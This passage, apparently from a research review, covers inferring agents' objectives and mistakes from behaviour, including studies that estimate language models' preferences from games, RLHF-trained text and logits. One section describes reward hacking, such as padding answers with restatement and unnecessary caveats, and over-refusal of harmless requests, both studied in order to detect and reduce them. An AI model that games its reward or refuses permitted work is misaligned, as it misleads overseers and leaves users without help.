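Some researchers have estimated the beliefs themselves. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues that attributes tennis professionals' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs about their chances. They also cite laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025), in which people's mistakes came from beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule, and describe a model of YouTube commenters by Hoiles and colleagues (2020), which estimates both what people value and how much effort attention takes. The tennis approach needs a known objective, and the purchasing agent's is unknown, so the observer would have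 to infer the agent's beliefs from something other than its orders.

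## Can an agent's errors be learned instead of assumed?

An observer could try to learn both an agent's errors and its objective from the same record of behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if they can predict the agent perfectly.

A *planner*, p, is a decision model that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function r such that p(r) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

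The purchasing agent with the old price list orders from A every week, although B is 100 dollars cheaper. The table shows five pairs that reproduce its orders exactly and, for each pair, which supplier an assistant should use if it accepts that pair.

| Planner | Reward | Best supplier for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option, using the old price list | Saving money | B |
| Picks the best option, using current prices | 1 for ordering from A, 0 for B | A |
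| Picks the worst option, using current prices | −1 for ordering from A, 0 for B | B |
| Orders from A whatever the reward | None | Either |
| Picks the worst option, using the old price list | Spending money | A |

The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first row. Any planner-reward pair can be reversed this way without changing the behaviour. In a single softmax choice, for example, the log-odds of A are λ times its advantage, so changing the sign of both λ and the advantage leaves the log-odds the same. IRL methods avoid this problem only because they assume λ is positive.

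An assistant that acts on the wrong pair may do a lot of harm. Its *regret* is how much worse its policy does than the best policy, measured by the agent's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, if no reward can be ruled out, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose either supplier A or supplier B is better by 100 dollars a week, but the assistant can't tell which. Using each supplier half the time loses 50 dollars a week either way, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss.

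Watching the agent in more environments can help when the observer knows its decision model. It may not help when the observer must learn that model too, because an agent that minimises its reward in every environment behaves exactly like one that maximises the opposite reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, and some of these pairs look contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the contrived ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four premises:

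- Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
- A little extra code turns the policy into a contrived pair, such as a perfect planner that values doing whatever the policy does. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
- Reversing a pair also takes little code, so the true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
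- A pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's aims and mistakes contains information that isn't in the policy, which makes it more complex than the contrived pairs.

The first three hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in a single character, but only if they already knew the true pair.

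The fourth premise is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need many such details. It would also need to settle questions, such as which choice in a puzzle is rational, on which people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

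This argument is less convincing for simple software. The shortest description of the purchasing agent's policy may well be "minimise cost using the old price list", which is the true pair. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable, so preferring shorter descriptions could favour the true pair. But a different programming language could easily change the lengths by more than ten bits, and the observer has no neutral way to choose a language.

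People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them and enough data would let a machine infer the rest.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, propose assumptions for learning an agent's errors from its behaviour. They first assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, since an agent that consistently minimises its reward also meets the condition. So they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks.

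An observer could give the purchasing agent a test purchase where only the total bill matters. If the agent still chose A, the observer would conclude that it had the wrong price. But this works only if the agent pursues the goal of the test. An agent that favours A might also choose it in the test, and the observer would mistake its preference for an error.

### Choosing from a list of biases

The most cautious approach is to list the possible errors in advance and infer from an agent's behaviour which ones it makes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled agents that choose by softmax with an unknown precision. These agents may also have false beliefs, and may discount the future hyperbolically, as either naive or sophisticated discounters. The observer starts with a uniform prior over these parameters, within set limits,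 then uses the agent's actions to calculate a joint posterior over its preferences, beliefs and biases. The list includes no agent that minimises its reward, which rules out the reversed explanation from the start.

They tested the method on small maps with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. On one map, a person walks towards the café but turns into a donut shop on the way, although the other branch is closer to where they started. An optimal agent who knew the map would not take this route, whether it preferred donuts or the café. The model infers that the person is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If the person is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, because they set out for it, but not so much more that they could walk past the donut shop.

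In another test, the person chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking a long detour around the donut shop on the way to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 27 of them (54%) thought the person preferred the café. This is hardly distinguishable from an even split, so it shows that many people allow for temptation, but not that most do. The differences were larger when 120 people rated explanations for single trips, knowing that the person had liked the café before and knew which places were open. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

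Inferred preferences can match human judges' views and still be wrong, because people may share a mistaken normative assumption that the model then reproduces. The method also can't find an error that isn't on its list of possible errors.

### Learning what the agent believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine use an agent's behaviour to estimate its beliefs about what its actions do. They assume that the agent plans well given those beliefs and chooses actions by softmax, so its action values depend on p̂, the transition probabilities it believes in, instead of the true ones. Maximum-entropy IRL takes the transition probabilities as known and infers the reward r. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks where they know r and find the p̂ that makes the agent's actions most probable. They then use p̂ to infer the agent's reward in new tasks.

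One task isn't enough to learn what a person believes their actions do. If they are trying to reach a door, any behaviour would look sensible if they believed that every action leads straight to it. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried allowing only beliefs in which each action leads to a place that at least one action could really reach. This improved accuracy in simulations where the agent's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

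In a simulated grid world, maximum-entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards of an agent with false beliefs when it assumed the agent's beliefs were true, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without any known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then inferring the rewards. Reddy and colleagues support this result by citing Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, which shows how hard it is to infer an agent's rationality and rewards at the same time.

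They also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, and the observer knew that the players wanted to land. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The fitted beliefs described a slower version of the game, in which the same actions would have worked better.

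The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where the player expected each action to take the craft, and substituted the action most likely to take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues couldn't check the learned beliefs directly, because nobody knows exactly what the players believed. They treated the assistant's success as evidence that the learned beliefs matched the players' actual ones. But the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and flying more slowly might have helped even if the players had understood the physics perfectly.

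### What the agent overlooks

An agent may also plan well with correct information but leave some of it out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who considers only some of the objects on the road. Before setting off, the driver picks a set of objects C with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

Here V(C) is how well the driver would actually do if they planned as if only the objects in C existed, |C| is the number of those objects, and H(C) is a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. The driver then follows the best plan for the simplified road. The observer knows the reward and estimates the biases.

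Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, on which a car slips sideways 40% of the time. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 trips per driver, the researchers could estimate the biases about ice and cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with a strong bias against noticing one will usually take it into account, so the bias has little effect on behaviour.

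They then compared their approach with standard IRL on 100 trips by one simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. IRL was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice, which could differ for ice between cones, and adjust the discount factor and the amount of randomness. Even so, its best-fitting driver behaved more erratically than the original and sometimes missed the goal. The original driver used two icy patches between the cones about equally often, while the IRL driver mostly used the first.

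Banerjee and colleagues picked this road to show that such failures can happen, so their result is weak evidence of how common they are. They also allowed only a few changes to the reward. With a separate reward for every action in every state, IRL could have matched how often the driver took each action on this road, as the log-policy reward does, but the inferred reward would have been a poor guide to other roads.

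The method also worked with more realistic traffic. Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from recordings of real roads, put 215 simulated drivers into them, and recovered three attention biases from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving each. They haven't yet tested it on human drivers, and they haven't inferred rewards and attention together. The purchasing agent requires inferring both, because if it ignores the risk of an empty warehouse, it may place the same orders as an agent that knows the risk and doesn't mind it.

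### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues went furthest and tried to learn the planner itself, without listing beliefs or biases. They used a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm, but with details that can change to fit an agent's behaviour. Once the network imitates the agent's planning, the observer can look for the reward that would make it produce the agent's actions.

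The experiments simulated 12 kinds of agent on grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some planned optimally, some were short-sighted, some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Half of the 12 kinds also chose actions with softmax noise. Each method learned from 8,000 policies.

In one version, the observer knew the rewards behind 7,000 of these policies and had to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In another, it knew none of the rewards. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The table shows how much true reward someone would earn by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

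| Method | All 12 agents | Optimal agent | Optimal agent plus softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to assume softmax choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner learned with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
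| Exact planning algorithm, errors ignored | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the agent's planner was safer than assuming the wrong one. The observer didn't need to know in advance whether the agent was noisy, and on average it earned more reward than it did with either fixed assumption.

But the network was only an approximate planner, and for agents without noise this drawback outweighed its benefits. With four of the five biased but noise-free agents, the exact algorithm earned 96–99% even though it ignored their biases, while the learned planners earned 82–92%. Working out which square the agent valued most was usually enough on these grids, and a biased agent often still ended up there.

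The observer with no starting point shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can arise in practice. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, more than any other method. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless. A wrong planner and a wrong reward can still predict well together if their errors cancel out.

Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers will need something between a fully learned planner and a fixed list of human biases. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but observers would still need a starting point or some known rewards.

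### When the agent is still learning

Some errors disappear as the agent gains experience. An observer who treats early and late choices alike will mistake the agent's initial ignorance for part of its objective. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from such an agent's actions alone, when only the agent sees the rewards it earns.

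Their weaker assumption is that the agent's regret grows more slowly than time. When the situation stays the same, the agent's regret after T choices is

Regret = max Σ r(a) − Σ r(aₜ)

where both sums run over all T choices, and the maximum is what the best single action would have earned if the agent had taken it every time. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per choice falls towards zero.

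Suppose B is 100 dollars a week better than A, and the agent learns this by trying both. If it orders from A in 10 of the first 100 weeks, its total regret is 1,000 dollars, an average of 10 dollars a week. If it orders from A in 100 of the first 10,000 weeks, its total regret rises to 10,000 dollars, but the average falls to 1 dollar a week.

An observer can recommend a supplier to such an agent almost as well as the agent can choose one, by recommending whichever supplier the agent used last. The observer repeats each of the agent's mistakes a week later and adds at most one of its own, because its first recommendation is a guess. In the 100-week example, the observer's regret is at most 1,100 dollars. If the best action depends on the state, the observer needs a first guess for each state, but the method is otherwise the same.

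However, the observer can't learn how much better B is. An agent that orders from B every week has no regret if B is better by 1 dollar, by 1,000 dollars or not at all. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these values, and seeing more orders from B doesn't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee an accurate reward function from a no-regret learner.

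Their stronger assumption is that the agent chooses by softmax, using estimates accurate enough that their total error also grows more slowly than time. The agent's occasional orders from A are now informative. The observer counts how often the agent has taken each action and converts the frequencies into reward differences, as if the agent had used the same rewards all along. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks towards zero, as long as the observer knows the precision and no action becomes too rare.

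Convergence can be slow. Suppose the agent orders from B 8% of the time during 50 weeks with the old price list, then 92% of the time after it receives the new one. With λ = 0.025, the observer's estimate of B's advantage would change as follows.

| Weeks observed | Overall share of B | Estimated advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | −$100 |
| 100 | 50% | $0 |
| 500 | 84% | $66 |
| 5,000 | 92% | $95 |

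An observer who knew when the new list arrived could discard the first 50 weeks and get close to 100 dollars much sooner. The guarantee doesn't apply if the agent's estimates don't converge to the truth, which happens when it never receives the new list, or when it learns only from its own orders and hardly ever tries B.

The results are theoretical. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that an observer can also guarantee good recommendations from watching a softmax learner. They acknowledge that real people may never estimate their rewards as accurately as the model requires.

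### Assuming only low regret

Economists had already used low regret to estimate how much bidders value what they buy. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid for places beside search results. It assumes only that each advertiser has low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have done much better on average than the bids the advertiser made. The usual approach makes the stronger assumption that every advertiser's bid is the best response to the others.

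Suppose an advertiser's bids over a month bring 100 clicks and cost 100 dollars. The observer knows the auction's rules and the other bids, so it can calculate that a fixed lower bid would have brought 60 clicks for 40 dollars, and a fixed higher bid 150 clicks for 200 dollars. Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser, and ε its regret for the month, both in dollars. Then

100v − 100 ≥ 60v − 40 − ε

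100v − 100 ≥ 150v − 200 − ε

If the advertiser has no regret, v must lie between $1.50 and $2.00. If the advertiser may have lost up to $10 through poor bidding, the range widens to $1.25 to $2.20. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore recover a set of values for each level of regret instead of a single estimate. They apply the method to data from Microsoft's search advertising.

This is consistent with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' impossibility result, which applies to an observer who knows nothing about the rewards. Here the observer knows what every bid would have cost. The payments set a scale in dollars, and the advertiser's choice between more clicks and lower costs shows roughly what a click is worth to it.

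The method also avoids mistaking some kinds of inertia for a preference. Suppose supplier A is 100 dollars a week cheaper for 40 weeks, then B is 100 dollars a week cheaper for 12, and the purchasing agent never leaves A. An observer who assumes the agent chooses optimally every week will infer from the last 12 weeks that it values something about A at 100 dollars a week or more. But always ordering from B would have cost 2,800 dollars more over the whole period, so the agent has no regret even if it cares only about price.

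If B stays cheaper for another year, always ordering from B would have saved 2,400 dollars over the two years, or about 23 dollars a week. The agent must then prefer A to B by at least that much, have an average regret of 23 dollars a week, or some combination of the two. Its orders don't show which, so the observer has to decide how much regret is plausible, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

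## What has been inferred about language models' objectives?

An observer can copy and restart a language model, and can also write an objective into its prompt to test whether a method recovers it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses this test on its Preference-Behavior Model, which estimates what a language model values together with five ways its choices may depart from those values.

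The language models played three games with a scripted partner. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

- In the public goods game, a player who contributes a token gets back less than one token, but the two players together usually gain.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them.
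- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock. Drawing too much lowers the returns and can destroy the stock.

Choices also changed an environmental score that was visible to the model but earned nobody any tokens. The prompt included the rule the partner would follow, so the observer and the language model had the same information about what the partner would do.

### Preferences and five kinds of imperfection

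Let X be the model's own money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental score. The model's utility is

U = {w_money[(1 − η)X + ηY] − w_gap|X − Y| + w_env E}/10

Here η is altruism, the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money. A positive w_gap means that the model dislikes inequality, and a negative one means that it likes it. The three weights must satisfy

w_money + |w_gap| + w_env = 1

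As with any softmax agent, choices alone can't separate the scale of the weights from the precision λ. They reveal only η and the rates at which the model trades one outcome for another. For example, a model with w_money = 0.25 and w_env = 0.5 would give up two tokens for one unit of the environmental score. Making the weights sum to one fixes their scale and still allows any trade-off rate.

Under this condition, if w_gap is zero, w_money must rise by as much as w_env falls, so the two changes are a single finding.

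To choose an action, the model either plans ahead to the end of the game, with discount factor γ, or considers only the current round. In both cases it uses the softmax rule with a repetition bias given earlier, except that b is now on the log-odds scale and corresponds to the earlier λb. Let p_full and p_one be the choice probabilities that result from planning ahead and from considering only the current round. If ω is the probability of considering only the current round and ε the probability of a lapse, in which the model picks one of the k available actions at random, the full choice rule is

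P(a|s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a|s) + ω p_one(a|s)] + ε/k

Suppose a model that puts all its weight on its own money is in the last round of a public goods game, where each token it contributes costs it a net 0.4 tokens. Its precision is 20. If it contributed three tokens in the previous round, it will contribute three again 5% of the time without a repetition bias, and 12.5% of the time with a repetition bias of b = 1. An observer who left out b would have to attribute the extra contributions to altruism, low precision or lapses.

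The repetition bias affects only the current choice. The simulated agent plans as if it will pick the best action in every later round, so it doesn't foresee its own habit. The utility function also has no switching cost. That is reasonable in these games, where changing a contribution costs nothing extra, but elsewhere the Preference-Behavior Model would attribute the effect of a real switching cost, like the purchasing agent's, to habit.

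Abels and colleagues estimated all the parameters together by Bayesian inference. Their priors favour precise, far-sighted choice with few lapses, and λ can't be negative, which excludes an agent that tries to do badly. These are the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The prior on b is symmetric around zero, so it favours neither repetition nor alternation.

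### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

The study tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied the length (one to five rounds), the payoffs, the initial inequality and the partner's rule. The models played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the rest once. They did this without instructions about what to value, and again with each of 24 *personas*, short texts that gave such instructions. That comes to about 315,000 playthroughs.

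The models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions adapted from behavioural economics or written for the study. Some asked them to divide money between themselves and a passive recipient, and others asked them to choose between keeping money and supporting an environmental cause. The researchers fitted the same utility function to the answers, with only precision and lapses as behavioural parameters.

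Without a persona, all three models gave their own and the other person's money about equal weight in the questionnaires, but their estimated altruism (η) was close to zero in every game. This difference is large enough to reverse a decision. If each token contributed to a public good returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, a player who considers only the two players' money should contribute everything when η is above one third and nothing when it is below.

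The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games than in the questionnaires, and was close to zero for every model in the common-pool game. Inequality had little weight in either setting.

Abels and colleagues checked whether the difference affected behaviour by using the questionnaire estimates to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there are no future rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the estimates predicted, so poor planning can't fully explain the gap. Looking only at the final round doesn't rule out inertia, though, because in any game longer than one round the model has an earlier choice to repeat, and the questionnaire estimates don't include a repetition bias.

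The two settings may also have measured different things. The questionnaires offered support for a stated environmental cause, while the games reported abstract environmental units. A model may also give less weight to a partner it knows is following a fixed rule than to an ordinary recipient. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from a real change in what the model pursues.

### Finding an objective that someone wrote in

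The personas give the observer something close to a known objective. Of the 24 profiles, 23 had a target for each relevant weight, and the other instructed the model to care about none of the outcomes. Across all the weights, the correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game, compared with 0.83 in the questionnaires.

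These correlations are high partly because many of the targets are extreme. The table shows average estimates for particular targets.

| Target in the persona | Estimate from games | Estimate from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on money 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Weight on inequality −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
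| Weight on inequality −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The method easily distinguishes a selfish persona from an altruistic one, but in the games it hardly distinguishes a weight of a third on money from a half. The numerical targets are also inexact, because the personas describe priorities in words and the researchers chose the corresponding weights. For instance, they gave equality a weight of one half when a persona placed "especially strong importance" on it and cared equally about both players' money.

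The estimates also varied by game. When the persona cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely there, or the common-pool game may provide less information about this weight, because drawing less from the stock can both protect it and earn the player more money.

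### Does the repetition bias matter?

Abels and colleagues compared their model with simpler versions on scenarios they hadn't used to estimate it. One version fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and fitted only the behavioural parameters. Its predictions were worse on all six measures in every game, so the estimated preferences contain information about behaviour that the targets don't. Another version fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect choice with full planning, and it also predicted less well.

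These comparisons show that the five behavioural parameters are useful together, but not which of them are useful individually. Abels and colleagues report no fitted values of b and don't test the model with only b set to zero. Their results therefore don't show whether the three language models had a repetition bias, or how much ignoring it would change the estimated preferences.

The games were also too short to reveal much about inertia. Models had at most four earlier moves to repeat, and if all five game lengths were equally common, a third of the decisions were first moves, with nothing to repeat. In the goal-switching experiments described earlier, drift was greatest after much longer records.

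Even a large positive b would not necessarily show that a language model repeats its moves out of habit. Suppose a model contributes five tokens every round because it follows a rule that giving half is fair. The utility function has no term for this rule, so the fit would probably attribute some of the constancy to habit. Guiomar and colleagues' optimal player likewise had a positive inertia weight without any built-in habit. A better test would change only the model's record of its previous move.

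### From one game to another

An objective estimated in one game should help predict behaviour in another. For most weights, estimates from two games correlated about as strongly with each other as with the persona's targets, and sometimes more strongly. Questionnaire estimates generally matched the game estimates less closely, especially for the weights on money and the environment.

Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting them. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the persona's target preferences. The main exceptions were some predictions for the common-pool game with Qwen, and predictions from the common-pool game to the public goods game with Muse. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because that game resembles both of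 the others.

The transferred model also gave much higher probabilities to the language models' choices than the perfect planner did. But this is a weak test, because the perfect planner gives almost no probability to any action except the best one, so it does very badly whenever a language model deviates. The comparison also doesn't show whether the transferred preferences helped or only the transferred behavioural parameters did. Combining the persona's targets with behavioural parameters from the other game would have separated the two effects.

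The figures for predictive transfer cover only models with personas, and the same persona was in the prompt for both games. They therefore show that a language model follows an instruction fairly consistently across games, but provide less evidence about what a model pursues when nobody has told it what to value.

### Recovering a reward from text

Other studies infer rewards from the text that language models write. Many of these models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to write text that scores highly with a reward model, a separate program usually fitted to people's judgements of which responses are better. Researchers who run this training themselves know the reward, so they can check whether IRL recovers it from the trained model's text.

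Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) used a maximum-margin method, like the earliest IRL algorithms. They trained small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's responses above the original model's responses to the same prompts. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of texts as toxic or non-toxic.

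The recovered reward detected toxicity slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward. An exact copy of the classifier would have scored the same as the classifier, so this test measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the training reward. The method also paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model, so the relevant difference was already built into the data. An auditor who doesn't know the objective couldn't select pairs this way.

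In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax choice between two options, in this case the trained model's response and the original model's response to the same prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the text.

The method compares a response from the trained model with one from the original model, and treats the trained model as if it had chosen its own response and rejected the other. This "choice" is only a modelling device, because the trained model was never shown the original model's response.

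The ground truth was again a toxicity classifier. The recovered reward ranked the trained model's response higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion. Given one toxic and one non-toxic text chosen at random, it scored the non-toxic text higher 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. When the training reward measured helpfulness instead, the figure was 70% for both models.

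Feeding in the data over five rounds made the distribution over rewards much narrower than a single round did, but accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five). Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity. But a narrow distribution means only that few rewards of the assumed form still fit the data, so an observer can become very confident in a wrong answer, as in the case of the old price list.

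In a second, more informative check, Bou and colleagues used the recovered rewards to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The first reward could rank existing texts reasonably well, but it failed when used to train a model to write new texts that would score highly.

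They also added irrelevant marker words to some prompts. Uncertainty about the reward identified the affected responses much better than the toxicity score did, so it is useful for detecting text unlike the training data. But it provides little information about the objective, because for a weighted sum of features, uncertainty normally grows as a text's features move away from the average, whatever the true reward is.

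### Separating the reward from old tendencies

A trained language model inherits most of its behaviour from the model it started as. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, take this into account. If y is a response to a prompt x, and π₀ is the original model's policy, they assume that the trained model's policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(λR(x, y))

This is the policy that RLHF would produce if it perfectly balanced a higher reward against staying close to the original model. It has the same form as Gershman's model of perseveration, with the original model's tendencies in place of the agent's usual actions. A response that the trained model gives often because the original model did isn't evidence of a high reward.

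For example, suppose training raises the frequency of one response from 40% to 44% and that of another from 1% to 10%. The first response is still far more common, but the logarithm of the ratio of new to old frequency is 0.10 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The observer therefore infers that training rewarded the second much more.

This resembles the log-policy reward, which failed because it mixed immediate rewards with the value of later states. Here, the whole response is a single action with no later states, so once the scale is fixed, the reward is known up to a constant for each prompt. However, the method assumes that training reached its optimum. If training stopped early or had side effects, the recovered reward reflects how the model changed, which may differ from what the training was meant to achieve.

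Computing the exact probability of every possible response would be impossible, so Beigi and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four responses from the original model. The reward that does this best is the one in the formula, up to scale and the constant for each prompt.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, using five known reward models. The recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84–88% of pairs. When they trained the original model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to the RLHF model's 46–49% of the time (50% would mean no overall preference).

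The method is meant to find *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score highly without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by padding its answers because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into thousands of features and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to responses already labelled as hacked. For one model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats. The flagged part of the reward distinguished hacked from normal responses better than response length or the original reward did. Penalising such features during further training reduced another model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

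The recovered reward doesn't show which features are mistakes. Padding and helpfulness both raise it, so someone has to provide examples of what counts as hacking, typically 100 to 500. Their choice of examples is another normative assumption. Because the method depends on these examples, it can't be relied on to find a kind of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

None of these three text studies can distinguish inertia from preference, because each compares responses to separate prompts and includes no repeated choice that could depend on an earlier one.

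### Objectives from a single choice

The most direct measurements come from asking a language model to choose between two options by producing a single token. The model first calculates a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could produce, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the same as the economists' model of choice with private shocks, and interpret the logits as the values of the options. Researchers can read the logits of an open-weight model directly, whereas economists have to infer values from people's choices. For other models, researchers have to estimate the values from repeated answers.

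The known part of the randomness is the *temperature*, the number by which the logits are divided before the softmax step. It acts as the reciprocal of the precision λ, so a lower temperature makes choices more consistent. An observer who knows the temperature won't mistake this consistency for a stronger preference.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. One question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They assumed that each model values an investment as a quadratic function of its return and risk, with one unknown, the model's aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, to a degree that varied by developer. These default attitudes can't be checked against an independent ground truth, but when Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model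 to have particular attitudes to risk, its choices matched the targets closely.

They also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. The models ranked investments consistently, almost always preferred more return for the same risk, and responded smoothly to small changes. However, moving an investment to another position in the list could change how much the model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others.

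Effects like these often leave the ranking intact. Suppose being listed first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an option. If a model prefers one investment by 3 log-odds, it will choose that investment 97% of the time when it's listed first and 92% when it's listed second. If the model prefers it by only 0.2, the figures are 67% and 43%, so the apparent preference depends on the order. Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the 0.2, as long as the bias is the same size in each order. Reading the logits isn't enough to reveal an objective, because the logit for "A" also includes any tendency to favour the letter A or the first option.

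Abels and colleagues describe work that estimates language models' willingness to pay, including how much they value travel time. They also cite Cook and colleagues (2026), who infer dislike of inequality from how models divide money, and discounting from how models search for a job in a simulation.

### Is there a stable objective to find?

Choices that depend on the wording of the prompt may not reveal a stable objective. Abels and colleagues cite studies in which language models' preferences changed with the order of the options, how researchers asked, the persona or the reasoning settings, and others in which a model's stated preferences did not predict its later behaviour. Their own comparison of questionnaires and games adds to this evidence. If a model gives a stranger's money as much weight as its own in one setting and almost none in another, neither figure can be called its level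 of altruism.

The claim that a language model has an objective can be tested only by fitting a reward to its choices under some prompts and checking whether that reward predicts its choices under others. Treating the prompt as part of the state allows the reward to depend on it, but a reward that can change with every prompt can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing about the next prompt.

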